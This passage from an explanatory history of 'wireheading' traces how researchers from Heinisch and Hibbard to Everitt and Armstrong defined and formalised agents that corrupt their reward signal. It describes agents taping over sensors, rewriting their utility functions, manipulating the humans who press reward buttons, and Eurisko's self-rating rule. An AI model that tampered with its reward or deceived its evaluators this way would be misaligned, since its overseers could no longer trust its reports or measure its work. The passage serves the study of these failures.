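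Others continued to use the broad sense. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a LessWrong post from December 2012, describes how AIXI would hack its input channel to observe only good things. It calls this wireheading and links to Heinisch's definition, although under Tyler's scheme it would be the pornography problem.

### Whose utility is the true one?

Heinisch's and Tyler's definitions both required a true utility to compare the counterfeit with. One commenter wrote that if evolution sets the standard, diet soda and birth control are wireheading too. Heinisch replied that this follows only for someone who considers genetic fitness their true utility function. Another commenter asked about a person who has electrodes implanted and signs a statement that their true utility function calls for this. That person would not be a wirehead, because they have no gap between true and counterfeit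 utility to exploit.

Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, raised a related objection about machines. When a human wireheads, one part of the personality gets what it wants at the expense of other parts, which may care about friends or the state of the world. An AI that seizes its reward may have no such conflict. It is doing exactly what its definition specifies, and this is a failure only relative to its programmers' intentions and ideals.

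AIXI's rule has no term for the true reward, so for AIXI the "true utility" in Heinisch's definition would have to be the programmers' utility. Heinisch came close to accepting this by warning about discrepancies between an AI's "true purpose" and the specification of its utility function.

The objection is weaker for some accidents. If a hardware fault flips a digit in the stored utility function, the agent no longer matches its own definition, whatever the programmers intended. In that respect, an accident can be more clearly a malfunction than a deliberate hack. But the objection still applies to a jammed sensor, because the program runs as written.

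Yudkowsky also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, to suggest what a better specification would look like. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Suppose an AI in this world should maximise the number of gliders, but receives information only from the few cells that touch its "screen". Yudkowsky doubted that any quantity computed directly from the screen would correspond to the number of gliders elsewhere. The AI would have to use the screen to update a model of the grid, and then count the gliders in the model. Yudkowsky thought that even then, plausible small errors might still lead to wireheading.

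### Hibbard's utility over a learned model

By then, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had published a mathematical version of this idea. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes the delusion box as "in a sense a formalization" of wireheading and proposes a utility function that gives an agent no motive to use the box.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) argues that the box is the right test. The reinforcement-learning agent raises its reward by its own action, as the rat did by pushing the bar, which he calls a "precise analogy". Agents without a reward signal can't match the rat exactly, but he considers the box a natural way to extend the idea to them.

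The analogy puts Hibbard on the active side. It fits less well on the origin of the shortcut, because the experimenters wired up the rat, while the agent has to program the box itself.

Hibbard's agent calculates utility in two steps. It first learns a model q, the most probable explanation of everything it has done and observed. It then calculates utility from the states of the world in that model:

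u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, and z is one possible history of the world's hidden states. The formula averages the utility of every possible z, weighted by the probability of z given h. If a cleaning robot's model gives a 70 percent chance that the floor is clean, and a clean floor has utility 1 and a dirty floor 0, the result is 0.7.

The history h includes actions, so if the robot tapes over its sensor, h records that. The model has learned that a taped sensor reads "clean" over any floor, so the next "clean" reading is no evidence about the floor and does not raise the utility. Hibbard compares this to watching a film, which changes his beliefs about a make-believe world but not his beliefs about his dogs in the kitchen.

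One of Hibbard's examples lets us compare the two kinds of agent. A lamp in another room is either on or off. A coin toss decides its state every fourth step, and it stays the same in between. At each step, the agent guesses the lamp's next state. It normally sees the lamp through a camera, but it has a delusion box that can replace the camera's image.

Hibbard calculates that with the box off, the model-based agent can be right for certain on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box always on, it can't see the lamp and is right half the time. Suppose instead that a reward-maximising agent earns 1 whenever the picture it receives matches its guess. It can program the box to display whatever it guessed.

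| Agent | What it scores | Box off | Box on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | Match between guess and picture | 0.875 | 1 | On |
| Model-based | Match between guess and lamp | 0.875 | 0.5 | Off |

With the box on, both agents are wrong about the lamp half the time. The reward maximiser still gets a perfect score, because its score no longer depends on the lamp.

The example is favourable, though, because the agent's task is to guess correctly, so information helps it directly. A model-based agent that wanted the lamp to be on but could not affect it would have an average utility of 0.5 with or without the box, so it would be indifferent. It would have a positive reason to keep looking only if it could use what it saw. Hibbard acknowledges that he has examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with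 an accurate model would place no extra value on further observation.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter later restated the result for utility functions that depend only on the "inner state", the part of the world that self-delusion does not affect. An agent with such a function has no incentive to delude itself. Hibbard told them that his own utility functions were different in spirit.

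Hibbard proves that the agent won't rewrite its utility function and then use the box, provided it changes itself only for a strict improvement and discounts the future at a constant rate. He illustrates this with his own refusal to become a methamphetamine addict. He values his health and his wife now, and he predicts from his model of the world that as an addict he would stop valuing them.

The proof also assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, which rules out most passive wireheading. Hibbard concedes that a real agent may be "unable to prevent other agents from corrupting its implementation". An intruder might not need access to the program, however. If the cleaning robot had received the intruder's pictures since its first day, its learned model could contain a clean floor that had never existed, and the robot would score that floor as real. Hibbard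 answers that bad models cause simpler disasters than wireheading, such as an agent that may shoot itself while drying its hair because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Learning creates a further difficulty for model-based utility. The agent's model is only approximate, so its designers will want it to update its utility function as the model improves. But Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent may score higher under its current function if it removes the updates. An agent with no incentive to fake its input could still have an incentive to interfere with its own design.

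### Yampolskiy's survey and "forced" wireheading

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed these arguments in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014). He described wireheading as triggering the reward system directly instead of performing the actions that are supposed to earn the reward. He counted forging money, cheating in exams and buying favourable reviews as human examples.

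The survey's only historical machine cases come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own goals and heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat sometimes left it running overnight and found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule appeared that only found highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which soon gave it a very high rating.

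Eurisko's own activity produced both failures, so they count as active. But the parasitic rule needed no plan to deceive anyone, because a rating system that rewards whatever is on the list will also reward a rule that adds itself to the list. The case therefore fits Heinisch's "exploits" better than "deliberately creates". To prevent such failures, Lenat moved the code that evaluated Eurisko's work out of the part that Eurisko could modify.

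Yampolskiy lists more elaborate possibilities for future machines. A system might simulate the press of its reward button, swap its goal for an easier one, award itself a million points for an action that used to earn one, or manipulate the people who reward it. He calls sensory illusions, including the delusion box, "indirect wireheading". He thus keeps Tyler's division but calls both halves wireheading. His list also includes a system that endlessly repeats a simple rewarded action and never reaches its real goal. This needn't involve tampering and may just be ordinary reward hacking.

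Yampolskiy doubts that sufficiently advanced agents will choose not to wirehead, a view he attributes to Omohundro, Dewey, Hibbard, Tyler and Yudkowsky, among others. Yudkowsky had argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. Yampolskiy replies that Gandhi is told what the pill does, whereas an agent that comes across a pill has to work that out. He concludes that an agent that judged changes to its reward function correctly 99 percent of the time, but made trillions of decisions a second, would go astray as soon as it was switched on.

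That conclusion treats every decision as a decision about self-modification, but a cautious agent could make very few of those. Even so, after 100 independent changes, the chance that it had judged them all correctly would be only about 37 percent. An agent that corrupted its reward this way would have done so without wanting to, and arguments about motive don't rule that out.

Yampolskiy writes in his conclusion that he has treated wireheading throughout as a potential choice by the agent, then adds cases in which the agent does not choose it. An enemy might reprogram a military robot by hacking it or infecting it with a virus, or capture and rewire it. He compares this to the brainwashing of prisoners of war, and calls for ways to detect changes due to "forced or self-administered wireheading", perhaps by monitoring the machine for unusual behaviour.

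That phrase applies the name to both forms, and "forced" is close in meaning to "passive". However, "forced" is broader because it also covers an enemy turning a robot against its owners, which requires changing what the robot pursues but not making its reward high.

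## 2016 to 2018: formal models of a corrupted reward

Yampolskiy had named a forced form of wireheading but had no model of it. Between 2016 and 2018, Tom Everitt of the Australian National University and several co-authors modeled wireheading mathematically in two ways. In the first model, the agent falsifies its own reward, and the model assumes this doesn't happen by accident. The second model depends only on whether the reward is false in the agent's current state, regardless of how the agent got there.

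### Learning from a reward that may be false

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* begins with an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can make its sensors report 1 whatever happens on the board. Hibbard's utility agents avoid this problem, but their designer has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal model of the world, and may be unable to read that model if it is inside a neural network. Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that could learn its utility function from rewards without gaining a reason to falsify them.

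In their model, a judge looks at the state s of the world and issues an inner reward, which is the true utility of that state. The agent doesn't see the inner reward. It receives

observed reward = d_s(inner reward)

where d_s is the self-delusion function of state s. If the sensors work, d_s changes nothing. If the agent has fixed its sensors to report 1, d_s turns every inner reward into 1. Ring and Orseau's agent programmed its delusion box directly, whereas here the falsification is a property of the state that the agent's action leads to.

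The agent has two sets of beliefs. B is a forecast of what it will receive, so B(r | s) is the probability that it observes reward r in state s, with the sensors in whatever condition they are in. C is its opinion of what the judge wants, so C(r | s) is the probability that s really is worth r. The two should agree when the sensors work. They come apart when the agent expects a tampered sensor to report a win in a position that it doesn't believe is a win. Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent to take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

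B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r.

The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as wireheading. It is enough to compare two probabilities.

Everitt and Hutter use a chess example to show why the constraint is needed. The agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is playing ordinary chess, where a loss is worth −1, and a 1/3 chance that the aim is to lose, in which case a loss is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. Without the constraint, the agent would do best to lose on purpose and jam its sensor at 1. It would take a reward of 1 for a lost game as proof that the aim is to lose, and so value its loss at 1. Learning from the reward therefore does not prevent wireheading by itself. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained value learner gives every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

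The constraint forbids this plan. The agent would be certain to observe a 1, but it gives a lost position only a 1/3 chance of deserving one. It may still lose with a working sensor, but the expected value of that is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. In general, the value of a permitted action a comes to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

summed over the possible states s and utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out of the formula. The agent judges an action by the state it is likely to produce, according to its present beliefs about the true utility function, and it can't raise that score by planning to mislead itself.

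The agent can still learn from the rewards that arrive. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't change someone's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. They compare a self-deluding agent to someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

They also tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The sensor could work, reverse the reward, always report −3 or always report 3. The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported 3. Under most settings, the constraint limited the value learner to states with working sensors. The value learner first needed two states in which the sensor definitely worked, to make its two sets of beliefs agree. Someone building such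 an agent would likewise need a few situations in which they could trust the reward.

### What the model assumes about accidents

The constraint removes a motive for wireheading but doesn't prevent every false reading. In the neutral position of the chess example, it allows the agent to jam its sensor at 0, because the agent already knows that the position is worth 0. The agent gains nothing by doing so. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges in a footnote to the published version that a permitted action could be self-deluding, but adds that "inadvertent self-delusion is typically implausible".

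In the longer version of the paper, Everitt and Hutter argue that in most realistic situations an agent has to act deliberately to delude itself. It usually has to give up something to do so, such as time it could have spent on the game, so an agent without an incentive is unlikely to do it. They concede that somebody else might wirehead the agent.

This argument works well for tape over a sensor, which somebody has to put there, but poorly for dirt or a part that wears out. The model depends on it, because one of its formal assumptions, labelled "Deliberate delusion", is that the agent receives exactly the reward the judge issues unless it deliberately interferes. The agent can treat the observed reward as evidence of the true one only under this assumption.

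Suppose the assumption fails in the chess example, and the sensor reports 1 after the agent loses a game honestly. Under the paper's formula, this one false reading makes the agent certain that the aim is to lose, because the formula has no term for a faulty sensor. The model stops after one action and one reward, but an agent that kept playing with this belief would try to lose every game. An accident in its reward channel would have changed what it was trying to do, even though it had no wish to wirehead.

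### When self-modification is harmless

An agent that does not tamper with its reward might still modify itself. A companion paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), describes a hypothetical chess agent that types its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

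| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Does it foresee that it will act differently after the change? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever one it will have at the time | Makes no difference | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | Has no preference, so it may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Makes only harmless changes |

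The hedonistic agent resembles Heinisch's agent that adds up the utility it registers at each step. The realistic agent refuses the command for the reason Omohundro gave. Hibbard's earlier proof applied to an agent that changed itself only if the change was a strict improvement. The 2016 theorem drops that condition and covers every optimal realistic agent, including one that breaks ties arbitrarily.

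The paper on self-modification gives accidents more attention than the paper on value learning does. The ignorant agent doesn't know that its actions can affect its own workings, so it takes no care to protect them. One example of self-modification is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Like the cleaning robot that drives over a sock, the rover does this unintentionally. The model doesn't cover changes that somebody else makes to the agent.

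The paper also narrows the term "wireheading" to mean an agent subverting the evidence or reward coming from its environment, which is "not a form of self-modification". By that definition, Heinisch's machine that rewrites its utility function to return the maximum isn't a wirehead. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function and, like Omohundro's argument, doesn't rule out tampering with the function's inputs.

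The result also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that fall slightly short of the best choice, by at most some amount ε at each decision. After t steps, the value that such an agent stands to lose through self-modification can be as high as

ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most it could possibly earn, which is 1/(1 − γ). Take an ε of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, so that the maximum is 10. In the worst case, the loss reaches about 0.1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts the future. Harm that lies far ahead looks negligible when the agent makes the change, but is no longer negligible when it arrives.

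This strengthens the case for Yampolskiy's worry about rare misjudgements, although it shows what could happen, not what usually would. But Tětek and colleagues found that self-modification does not increase the worst-case losses of agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or goals.

### Wireheading as a state

In 2017, Everitt proposed that an agent wireheads if it is in a state where the observed reward, which its sensors report, differs from the true reward, which a human supervisor would assign. Because this definition doesn't mention what the agent has done, the robot with a jammed sensor wireheads just as much as the robot that taped over its sensor. Taken literally, the definition even covers a sensor stuck at "dirty", since it requires only that the two rewards differ. In Everitt's examples, however, the false reward is always too high.

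Researchers disagreed about whether an agent could wirehead under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent watches a person act and infers what that person wants. Some thought it couldn't, because it uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Everitt and Victoria Krakovna constructed a counterexample, which also appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017).

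There are two states, s₁ and s₂, and the person prefers s₁. At each step, the agent can either choose the next state or let the person's action influence it. In s₁, the person's action has no effect on the next state, so the agent can't infer from it which state they prefer. In s₂, the person tries to return to s₁ and succeeds half the time. But the agent's senses are faulty in s₂, and it always sees the person trying to stay.

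Two explanations fit everything the agent observes:

- The person prefers s₁. The agent's senses are faulty in s₂, and attempts to leave s₂ succeed half the time.
- The person prefers s₂. The agent's senses are fine, and attempts to stay in s₂ fail half the time.

More observation won't help the agent choose between the two explanations, because both predict the same observations. If the agent considers faulty senses less likely than working ones, it will accept the second explanation and stay in s₂ permanently to try to please the person, even though the person wants to be somewhere else.

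One reader objected that the agent could move from s₁ to s₂ but the person couldn't. Everitt answered that this wasn't essential, because the move into s₂ could happen at random, provided the agent could remain there afterwards. The example therefore still works if the agent does nothing to reach s₂, breaks nothing, and neither looks for the fault nor knows that there is one.

### The corrupt-reward decision process

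The 2017 paper turns this idea into a general model. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard formal description of the states, actions and rewards in a reinforcement-learning problem. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, c_s, which may differ from state to state:

observed reward = c_s(true reward)

Suppose a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The function c_s, which maps the true reward to the observed one, turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. An agent that hijacks its reward channel is modeled the same way, since it has also reached a set of states where the observed reward is far from the true one. Mathematically, c_s plays the same role as the self-delusion function of 2016, but without the assumption that only a deliberate act can make the two rewards differ.

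The paper uses "wireheading" only for an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel and gives itself maximum reward. It lists the shower separately, as a sensory error, and calls both "reward corruption". Everitt thus used "wireheading" narrowly in this paper and very broadly elsewhere in the same year. The paper notes that in the basic model "the source of the corruption is unimportant", so the mathematics would be the same under either name.

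Reward corruption also covers cases where the reward channel works correctly. In one, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. The game counted the points correctly, but they were a poor measure of how well the agent raced. The model represents this failure, called reward hacking, in the same way as a broken sensor.

Without some limit on the possible corruption, no agent can be sure of doing well. The proof constructs a second world by replacing every true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 minus itself, and adjusting the corruption function so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. An agent that earns a true reward of 90 over 100 steps in one world earns 10 in the other, and it can't tell which one it is in. The robot may suspect that the reward in the shower is false, but as far as it can tell, the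 false reward could be the one for baking cakes.

Everitt and colleagues state the result in terms of regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows everything about its world. If every kind of corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Three further assumptions make the problem much easier: only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even so, a reward maximiser can miss almost all of the true reward available, and so can an agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. With 100 states that might be corrupt, either agent can miss 0.99 of a possible 1 at every step. This is because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a false reward of 1, no other observation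 contradicts it.

### Why an agent that arrives by accident stays

In a simple example of passive wireheading, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0 in a corrupt state, while both are 0.6 in a sound state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total of a constant reward is ten times the reward per step.

| Where the agent spends its future | Observed value | True value |
|---|---|---|
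| Corrupt state | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | 0 |
| Sound state | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the observed reward will stay in the corrupt state, at a loss to its designer of 6. The calculation is the same whether the agent was looking for the fault or someone pushed it into that state.

With the same numbers, an agent that knows about the corrupt state in advance has a reason to go there. It would accept up to four steps without reward to reach it, since 0.9⁴ × 10 is about 6.6, but not five, which would lower the value to 5.9. This agent needs a map of its surroundings that includes the fault, while an agent already in the corrupt state only has to prefer a reward of 1 to one of 0.6.

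Rare accidents can therefore be enough to trap an agent in the corrupt state. Suppose an agent never seeks out that state, but has a 1 percent chance of slipping into it at each step and always stays once it is there. The chance that it is still in the sound state is 37 percent after 100 steps and below 1 percent after 500.

Everitt and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and either one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They tested Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. After a million steps with one goal tile, the agent's observed reward averaged 0.92 and its true reward less than 0.01. The failure is the same as with the cleaning robot's blind spot, but the agent did not plan it. It tried the tiles, found the one with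 the highest observed reward and spent nearly all its time there.

### Second opinions and random choice

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from somewhere else. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning, and prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if it can check every state in one of two ways. It can check from a place where the designers guarantee that the information is sound, such as the laboratory, or, if at most q states are corrupt, it can check from more than 2q states and take a majority vote. With one corrupt state, checking from three states is enough, because at least two of them will give correct information.

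In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state. An agent that infers a person's wishes from their actions does a little better, but in the two-state example, all its evidence about the person's preference came from s₂, where its senses were faulty. Everitt and colleagues consider stories and careful human evaluations safer sources because they can describe a state the agent is not in. Even then, the agent could end up in a state where every story it hears praises it.

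The other remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra information. The agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, rather than choosing the state with the highest observed reward. With a threshold of 0.5 in the calculation above, it would choose either state with equal probability, and the expected true value would rise from 0 to 3.

Quantilisation works better when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, and high true rewards are as common as the model assumes, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step. On the grid with four goal tiles, the best quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77. With one goal tile, the best averaged 0.38. Results there varied widely between runs because an agent that happened to pick the corrupt tile stayed on it.

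The majority vote and quantilisation both rely on corrupt states being rare. This assumption is reasonable for a faulty shower, but less so for an agent that can corrupt its own sensor. If the robot has a roll of tape, every position in the house has two versions, one with the sensor clear and one with it covered, so half of all states are corrupt. Quantilisation's guarantee then allows a loss of about 0.91 per step, and a majority vote would need more vantage points than there are states. Only information from a guaranteed safe place would still help.

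Everitt and colleagues suggest that few of an agent's possible plans may involve wireheading, since overriding a sensor could take a very deliberate sequence of actions. They leave open the problem of corruption that the agent can influence, such as a delusion box it builds around itself. So although their definition treats passive and active wireheading alike, their remedies are better suited to faults that existed before the agent began acting.

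### Drift and deliberate editing

By 2018, Everitt and Hutter were treating accidents as a standard part of the problem. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, they ask whether each component of a reinforcement-learning system could be modified "by the agent's actions or other causes". Their opportunities for "wireheading", a word they put in quotation marks, include an AI accidentally damaging its reward function while improving itself. Their next paper on the subject, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), was offered as a replacement and adopted the term "reward tampering", which covers only the agent's own influence.

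In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, also from 2018, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguished goals that drift through ordinary learning from goals that an agent deliberately edits. Learning can change an agent's preferences, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. It can also change the agent's concepts while its preferences stay the same, as when someone who cares about pets decides that cows are pets too. They use "wireheading" only for the deliberate editing of one's motivations or picture of the world to make one's goals easier to attain. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might edit its picture of the world by simulating bunnies, because that would be easier than looking after real ones.

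The agent's own learning causes the drift, so this line depends on what the agent is aiming at rather than on what caused the change. Herd and colleagues give the example of an AI that begins by making people happy in conventional ways. As its understanding of happiness changes, it may decide that it can do better by forcing heroin on them. The AI would score highly by its own measure without doing what its designers wanted, but Herd and colleagues would call this drift because the AI wouldn't have set out to cheat. Their scheme doesn't cover the jammed sensor, which changes neither the robot's goals nor its concepts.

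They doubt that one design can prevent both problems. An agent with fixed goals that judges every plan by its predicted effect on the world should in principle refuse to edit its motivations, as the realistic chess agent does. But predicting every choice's full consequences takes a lot of computation, and people seem to do it for only some of their decisions. Fixed goals also make the other kind of drift more dangerous, because the agent's concepts keep changing as it learns while its goals stay in the programmers' original terms, which may no longer mean the same thing to the agent.

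## 2019 to 2025: competing definitions, and why they disagree

Herd and colleagues defined wireheading by what the agent is trying to do. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, argued that whether an agent is wireheading also depends on what people want from it. He described an AI that receives reward only when a human tester presses a button. The tester should press it if the AI seems to be behaving well, but the AI tricks the tester into pressing it.

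That looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a government inspector, and the AI's developers want the inspector to press the button and leave them alone, the software is doing what its developers want when it plays the same trick. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to a goal. By the same reasoning, the cleaning robot that tapes over its sensor isn't wireheading if its owner only needs a day of "clean" readings to show a landlord.

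One commenter suggested that an agent wireheads if it modifies itself so that its reward stays at the maximum whatever happens outside. Armstrong replied that this still requires the assumption that nobody wanted the maximum for its own sake. Another commenter pointed out that a heroin addict may feel they are simply getting what they want. Armstrong answered that addicts sometimes don't want the drug, and that he, a minor news addict, had done things he didn't want to do before, during or after doing them.

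### A narrow measurement channel

Later in 2019, Armstrong proposed a definition in *Defining AI wireheading*. In his definition, people have an implicit goal G and a "narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure progress towards it. An agent wireheads if it manipulates the channel instead of moving towards G, and the channel no longer measures G.

Armstrong's example is a weather-controlling AI that earns reward for increasing air pressure. It could rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that feeds the counter, or threaten the people who decide what to send down the wire. It could also take control of the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be terrible for people who wanted better weather, but Armstrong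 doesn't consider it wireheading, because it actually raises the pressure and changes the world on the same scale as the AI's intended goal.

This definition depends mostly on the word "narrow". Raising the air pressure by 1 percent takes about 120 grams of extra air in a dome that holds ten cubic metres, and about 50 trillion tonnes over the whole planet. Between the two, Armstrong imagines the domes growing until they merge into one dome around the Earth, which would not be wireheading. The domes stop counting as wireheading at no exact size. One reader replied that the intermediate cases might never come up, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

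Armstrong wanted a narrower definition than Heinisch's, which he thought covered nearly every example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimises for it. The carbon dioxide case can fit Heinisch's definition if the AI's model of the world doesn't record which gases the air contains. Armstrong excludes both that case and teaching to the test. A school that drills its pupils for an exam is aiming at the score, but it hasn't taken control of the exam, and teachers would use drilling and memorisation anyway.

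The boat-race agent that circled a lagoon for points is harder to classify. Armstrong thinks it probably wasn't wireheading, because the game is about steering around and hitting targets, and the agent had just found an unusual way to do that. If an agent found a similar loop in SimCity, a city-management game, Armstrong would be more inclined to call it wireheading, because the score there should reflect taxes, population and amenities, and the loop is narrow by comparison.

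Applying this definition requires judgements about the goal and about scale. The agent must do something to the channel, but it doesn't have to understand what it is doing. The robot with the jammed sensor therefore isn't wireheading, even though its sensor has stopped measuring the floor just as completely as a taped one.

### Six ways to interfere, and a test on a grid

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, define wireheading as an agent corrupting its own internal structure to get maximal reward without achieving the designer's goal. They focus mainly on cases where this is the rational choice for the agent. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, so its actions can affect its own sensors, memory and reward. They call their agents partially embedded because the agents can affect only some of these parts.

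Majha and colleagues draw each agent as a causal diagram. Each node stands for something that can vary, such as the state of the world or the reward, and an arrow shows that one thing affects another. The designer intends the agent's actions to affect only the state of the world. Every other arrow leading from an action is an opportunity to interfere, and they list six. The middle column below applies these to the cleaning robot.

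| What the agent changes | Cleaning robot | When it has a reason to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal | Writes a 1 into the memory cell | Whenever it maximises the signal |
| 2. Reward function | Rewrites the program so that every reading earns 1 | Whenever it maximises the signal |
| 3. Observation | Sends "clean" down the sensor's wire | If reward depends on observations |
| 4. Observation function | Tapes over the sensor | If reward depends on observations |
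| 5. Belief | Edits its stored belief to "the floor is clean" | Perhaps, if reward depends on beliefs |
| 6. Belief-updating rule | Treats every reading as evidence of a clean floor | Perhaps, if reward depends on beliefs |

The last column follows from the arrows, because an agent has a reason to change something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. In the simplest diagram, the reward comes straight from the state of the world, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying its observations. But a real cleaning robot's reward depends on its sensor, which adds an arrow from observation to reward and gives the robot a reason to tape over the sensor. Hibbard's proposal to calculate utility from the agent's model removes the benefit of covering the sensor, but Majha and colleagues worry that it creates a reason to edit the model. They leave open whether an agent that updates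 its beliefs correctly would do so.

They tested four of the six cases by extending a program from *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), which runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. The agent moves through a small maze looking for a tile that dispenses rewards. It receives a large penalty for bumping into a wall and a small one for moving. In the original demonstration, a blue tile changes the agent's sensors so that all its future rewards are the largest whole number JavaScript can safely represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent planned six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser until the blue tile came within that range, then went straight to the blue tile instead.

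Majha and colleagues added three versions in which the blue tile altered the reward function, the observations or the observation function. In each of their examples, the agent went to the tile. On grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20, agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the tile, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently went to it.

These tests confirm the reasoning in the diagrams, but they don't show an agent discovering how to tamper. Aslanides's agent headed for the blue tile before ever standing on one, so its planning must already have included what the tile would do. A robot that had never handled tape would first have to learn that tape makes the sensor read "clean".

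Majha and colleagues then define vulnerability by comparing two agents. A *dualistic* agent can affect only the state of the world, while a partially embedded one can also affect at least one of the other parts. Let Π_D(q) be the set of policies, or ways of behaving, of the dualistic agent in environment q, and Π_P(q) the set for the partially embedded agent. The embedded agent is

wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q), and

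strongly wirehead-vulnerable if Π_D(q) ∩ Π_P(q) = ∅,

provided this holds in every environment, apart from those where either set already contains every possible policy. If a robot always sweeps when it can't reach its sensor, but either sweeps or uses the tape when it can, it is vulnerable. If it always uses the tape when it can, it is strongly vulnerable. Majha and colleagues don't yet know how to tell the two kinds of agent apart reliably.

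They acknowledge that this definition includes some desirable behaviour. A robot that wiped dust off its own sensor would be changing its observation function, which a dualistic robot couldn't do, so it would count as wirehead-vulnerable. They also conjecture that every failure to share the designer's goal is either wireheading or an agent exploiting a flaw in the design of its reward function. The jammed sensor doesn't fit either category, because the robot hasn't corrupted anything and the designer may have specified the reward perfectly.

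### Why Everitt dropped the word

As late as June 2018, Everitt and Hutter listed wireheading among the reasons people consider reinforcement learning unsafe. Everitt later wrote in a comment on Armstrong's definition that he had "moved away from the wireheading terminology". He agreed that Armstrong had captured what people usually mean by it, which he translated as "tampering with goal measurement". But he preferred names that readers could understand without a definition, such as "reward function tampering" and "observation tampering".

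In his scheme, reward hacking is any case in which the observed reward differs from the true one. Its two subtypes are reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering, in which it modifies that process. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues divide tampering by whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its input. They write that the "source of the change", which Everitt's 2017 definition left out, separates tampering from accidents and from corrections by the user.

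The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which add nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards to an ordinary causal diagram. An agent has a tampering incentive for anything on a path from one of its actions to its reward, unless the rest of the path runs only through the agent's own later decisions. In that case, the agent only has a reason to get better information. A robot that scores its beliefs about the floor might therefore clean its camera lens to see where to drive, but it wouldn't tape a picture over the lens.

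### Rocks, diamonds and the present reward function

The running example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, its reward is

θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area).

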